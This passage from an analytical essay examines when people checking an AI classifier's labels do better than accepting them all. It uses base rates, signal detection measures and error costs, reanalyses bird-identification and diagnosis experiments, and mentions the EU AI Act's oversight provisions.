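The paragraph warns overseers about overreliance but not about the opposite error of overriding a correct output. Interpreting outputs correctly and understanding the system's limits should help with both errors, so the law still allows designers to address wrong rejections.

Awareness may also be hard to enforce, even for overreliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts the burden mainly on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. The radiologists and clinicians in these experiments made different errors depending on what the screen showed them, which supports the point about design.

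The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

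## What wrong rejections cost when the AI is usually right

In most of the image experiments, half of the AI's labels were wrong. PCNN shows one picture of each of the five most likely species, and in ordinary use its classifier labels 88.59% of bird photographs correctly. Users would see nearly eight correct labels for every wrong one, so they would have many more chances to wrongly reject a correct label than to catch a mistake.

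Let *p* be the share of labels the AI gets right, *a* the share of right labels that people accept and *r* the share of wrong labels that they reject. People judge correctly when they accept a right label or reject a wrong one, so

accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*.

On a balanced set, *p* is one half and the formula gives the plain average of *a* and *r*. Someone who accepts every label without looking has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, and scores exactly *p*. Checking the labels beats this only if

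*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r* > *p*,

which rearranges to (1 − *p*)·*r* > *p*·(1 − *a*). In words, people must catch more mistakes than they make wrong rejections. Dividing both sides gives the break-even condition:

*r* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*).

The left side is how many times as likely a person is to reject a wrong label as a right one, and the right side is the number of right labels for every wrong one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person has to be more than 99 times as likely.

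### The bird experiments at the classifiers' real accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues drew their right and wrong labels at random from the test photographs, so we can reweight the results to match the classifier's real accuracy. This is what would happen with 1,000 ordinary photographs if people behaved as they did in the experiment:

| | Right labels rejected | Wrong labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted | Accuracy |
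|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every label | 0 | 0 | 114 | 88.6% |
| Five pictures of the predicted species | 80 | 25 | 89 | 83.2% |
| PCNN | 179 | 56 | 58 | 76.3% |

The order is the reverse of the one in the experiment. PCNN users were 2.4 times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one, and the other group was 2.5 times as likely. At this accuracy, both groups would need a ratio of at least 7.8.

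The two displays do equally well when the classifier is right about 71% of the time. By coincidence, accepting every prediction does about as well as either display at that accuracy. PCNN would give the best results of the three with a less accurate classifier and the worst with a more accurate one.

In the steering experiment, CHM-Corr, the classifier whose patches users could choose, is right 83.27% of the time, so people who accepted every prediction would match that accuracy. With the rates that Nguyen and colleagues report, people would score about 81.0% with the static explanation and 82.2% with the interactive one. The gap between the two displays means little, since the rates behind it didn't differ significantly. But unlike the PCNN users, these participants, mostly machine-learning students, would do nearly as well as if they had accepted every prediction.

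This accuracy score counts rejecting a wrong label as a success, although the photograph still has no correct label. About 92% of the labels that PCNN users accepted would be right, compared with 88.6% of unchecked labels. But users would also reject the labels of 235 in every 1,000 photographs, and about three-quarters of those labels would be right.

### Would people reject as often if mistakes were rarer?

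All these figures assume that *a* and *r* would stay the same in ordinary use, but they might not. People who rarely see a wrong label may become more trusting, and so reject fewer right labels but also miss more mistakes. If PCNN's users still caught 49% of mistakes, they would have to accept about 94% of right labels, instead of 80%, for PCNN to do better than accepting everything.

People may also fail to adjust. Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) illustrates it with breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, eight with cancer test positive, but so do 99 without it. A positive result therefore means cancer only about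 7% of the time, and even doctors often guess far higher.

A person checking labels acts as a test, with a rejection as the positive result. PCNN users rejected 49% of the wrong labels and accepted 80% of the right ones. If the classifier is wrong 11.4% of the time, only 24% of their rejections would be correct. A user who doubts a bunting label and forgets how rarely the classifier errs will greatly overestimate the chance that rejecting it is right.

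Von Felten and colleagues tested how such neglect interacts with a biased AI. They asked 46 lay people to decide from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Each person judged 60 patients with each of two models. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue too often.

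When participants started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced model and 12% with the unbalanced one. When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one.

This comparison shows that people's willingness to use correct advice can change greatly when the AI makes different kinds of mistakes, even if it makes the same number of them. The rates from one bird experiment may therefore not apply even to another classifier with the same accuracy. The comparison doesn't test what happens when mistakes become rarer, because the researchers chose the cases so that both models were right exactly half the time.

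Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the model's bias and stopped relying on it. They may instead have been using the base rates. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, and much of the unbalanced model's advice was "dengue". Someone who took the instructions seriously had good reason to reject that advice, even when it was correct.

But participants didn't give the base rates much weight. Before they saw the balanced model's advice, they diagnosed dengue about 63 times for every 100 colds. The researchers count this as little neglect because dengue was the less common answer, but it is a high rate for people who had just read that Europe had reported six locally acquired cases. With the unbalanced model, diagnoses of dengue also became more common over the session, even in the answers people gave before seeing the model's advice.

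So telling users that a classifier is right 89% of the time might not be enough to stop them from rejecting its predictions too often.

### Ability and readiness to reject

In signal detection theory, *d*′ is the measure of sensitivity. A second measure, the criterion or *c*, is how much doubt a person needs before rejecting a label. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that audit recommendations, rejecting a flawed recommendation counts as a hit and rejecting a sound one as a false alarm. With the same convention for people and labels,

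*c* = −½ × [*z*(*r*) + *z*(1 − *a*)],

where *z* is the same conversion as in the formula for *d*′. A criterion of zero means that a person is as likely to reject a right label as to accept a wrong one. Above zero, the person leans towards accepting, and a lower criterion means a greater readiness to reject.

| | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Five pictures of the predicted species | 0.58 | 1.05 |
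| PCNN | 0.82 | 0.43 |

PCNN users seem to have been better at telling right labels from wrong ones and also much more willing to reject labels. Both changes raise accuracy on a balanced set. If only their willingness to reject had changed, the average of the two rates would have risen from 56.6% to about 60.4%, roughly half of the improvement to 64.5%.

At the classifier's real accuracy, the extra sensitivity would have raised people's accuracy from 83.2% to about 85.2% if they had kept their old criterion. The lower criterion reduces it by about nine points, to 76.3%.

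These calculations, like the earlier estimates of *d*′, use group averages. When people in a group have different criteria, averaging their rates before calculating *d*′ usually gives a lower value than a typical member's. PCNN users varied more than the other group in how often they accepted correct labels, so the display may have helped somewhat more than the table shows. The difference in *d*′ could also be due to chance, but the shift in criterion is too large for chance to explain.

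Sensitivity can be low for more than one reason. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are available and whether the person can detect them. If a leaf covers the beak, the cue is unavailable. A novice who sees the beak clearly but doesn't know what it means can't detect the cue, and more pictures or patches may not help.

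### Interfaces that move the criterion

An interface can make people more or less likely to give a certain answer without noticeably improving their ability to judge correctly. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words that included misleading clues. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

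Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people without AI. The criterion of the group that explored without a recommendation did not differ significantly from that of people without AI. The shift was about the same size with a recommendation and exploration tools (0.21) as with a recommendation alone (0.19).

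Participants in this experiment judged the puzzle, not the AI's answer, so a lower criterion doesn't mean they rejected more advice. Benk and Miller also describe performance as identical, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. A tool can still change which errors people make while barely changing their overall score, and that finding carries over to the birds. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different, so expertise may not protect people from this shift in errors.

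### How reluctant a good checker should be

The best criterion depends on how common mistakes are. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), it follows from the base rate, the person's sensitivity and the costs and benefits of each outcome. If both errors are equally bad, the best criterion for checking labels is

*c** = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / *d*′.

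The ideal criterion is zero on a balanced set. With PCNN at the classifier's real accuracy, it is about 2.5, while the users' actual criterion was 0.43. A person with their sensitivity and the ideal criterion would reject about four labels in 1,000 and score 88.64%, 0.05 percentage points more than someone who accepted everything. For practical purposes, these novices shouldn't have checked the labels at all unless mistakes were especially harmful.

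The people who steered CHM-Corr had a sensitivity of about 1.35 and a criterion of 0.44. Their ideal criterion would have been about 1.2. At that level they would reject 3% of right labels and 31% of wrong ones, and score about 85.8%, two and a half points above the classifier. They apparently knew enough to improve on it, but were too ready to reject for a world in which it is usually right. (They were judging a balanced set, where their readiness cost them little, so this isn't a criticism of what they did.)

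*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of people who take advice. People do best leaning towards neither accepting nor rejecting the AI's advice when they and the AI are about equally accurate, but they do better leaning towards accepting it when the AI is more accurate.

Another option is to ask people to check only the labels most likely to be wrong. For users like those in the PCNN experiment, that means labels with less than about a 71% chance of being right. The classifier's confidence could help select them, but low-confidence labels are often harder for people too. In their 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that the benefit of such an arrangement averaged only 0.02 points for birds.

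### How much a label change should count

In the steering experiment, the label changed in about 26% of the decisions where it had been right, and in somewhere between 53% and 72% of those where it had been wrong. To see how much a change should count in ordinary use, take 1,000 photographs, of which CHM-Corr labels 833 correctly:

| | Label stays the same | Label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original label right (833) | 613 | 220 |
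| Original label wrong (167) | 47 to 79 | 89 to 120 |
| Chance that the original is right | 89% to 93% | 65% to 71% |

After a label changes, the original label would still be right about two times in three, so a user with no other evidence should accept it. A user who rejected every label that changed would score between 70% and 73%, compared with 83.3% for accepting every label.

Because half of the original labels in the experiment were wrong, only about a third of those that changed were right, and rejecting them was usually correct. People who learned to distrust label changes there would be misled in ordinary use, where the classifier is usually right. On this estimate, a label change alone justifies rejecting the original label only if the classifier is right less than about 67% to 73% of the time.

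The calculation is rough because it uses published averages and only 18 people chose the patches. It also depends on how many patches they tried, since a changed label is weaker evidence that the original was wrong when people try more patches. With five independent selections per photograph instead of about two, 53% of the right labels and 85% to 96% of the wrong ones would change, and the original would be right in about three out of four cases where the label changed.

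Users also shouldn't count the same doubt twice. Labels with low confidence are probably easier to change, so a user whom the confidence score has already made cautious learns less from the change than the table implies. The radiologists who treated the AI's probability as a fully independent opinion made a similar mistake.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes how a person should combine their own judgment with a warning system, using one criterion when the system gives an alert and another when it doesn't. Applied to steering, this means that a user should need less evidence of their own to reject a label that has changed than one that hasn't, but should still need some. If the label "Rufous Hummingbird" changes and the beak in the photograph also looks wrong for that species, together they may justify a rejection that neither would justify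 alone.

A better warning signal could help people more than a more accurate classifier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a different paper from the one on language models, uses a mathematical model to show that people can do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. If steering changed only 5% of right labels and 60% of wrong ones, the original label would be right in only about 29% of the cases where it changed. Rejecting it would then make sense, even with a classifier as accurate as CHM-Corr.

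### When a missed mistake costs more

The calculations so far count a wrong rejection and a missed mistake as equally bad. When a missed mistake does more harm, as it may in medicine, a display that makes people reject more predictions can be worth using even though it lowers their accuracy.

Let *W* be the cost of a wrong rejection and *M* the cost of a missed mistake. The average cost per decision is

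*p*·(1 − *a*)·*W* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *r*)·*M*.

Accepting everything costs (1 − *p*)·*M*, so checking is cheaper when

*M* / *W* > [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*r* / (1 − *a*)].

For PCNN, the right side is 7.8 divided by 2.4, or about 3.2. PCNN is therefore better than accepting every prediction when a missed mistake is more than 3.2 times as bad as a wrong rejection. At that ratio, it is also about as good as the display that shows only the predicted species.

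Suppose a survey uses bird labels to decide where to build a wind farm, and accepting a wrong label does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These are the total costs for 1,000 photographs, counting each wrong rejection as 1:

| | Missed mistake costs 1 | Costs 10 | Costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every label | 114 | 1,141 | 2,282 |
| Five pictures of the predicted species | 168 | 967 | 1,853 |
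| PCNN | 237 | 758 | 1,336 |
| Rejecting every label | 886 | 886 | 886 |

If a missed mistake counts ten times as much as a wrong rejection, PCNN lowers the weighted error total by a third compared with accepting everything. If it counts 20 times as much, rejecting every label gives a lower total than PCNN, which in practice means ignoring the classifier and having an expert identify all the birds. PCNN is the best of these four options only when a missed mistake counts between about 3 and 12 times as much as a wrong rejection.

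The lower limit rises if correct rejections also cost something. If an expert must review every rejected photograph, each rejection costs the same whether the label was right or wrong. PCNN is then worth using only if a missed mistake costs at least 4.2 times as much as an expert's review.

Whether a user should reject the original label after a label change also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The original label is still right about two times in three, so rejecting it makes sense if a missed mistake is more than roughly twice as bad as a wrong rejection. If the label stays the same, a missed mistake has to be about 8 to 13 times as bad, again assuming the user has no other evidence.

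A balanced test set gives *a* and *r* equal weight. On ordinary photographs, this is the same as counting each missed mistake *p* / (1 − *p*) times as heavily as a wrong rejection, which is about 7.8 times for PCNN's classifier and about 5 times for CHM-Corr. PCNN's eight-point advantage in the experiment is therefore a fair measure of its value to someone who considers missing a mistake nearly eight times as bad as rejecting a right label. For someone who considers both errors equally bad, the same display makes the overall result worse.
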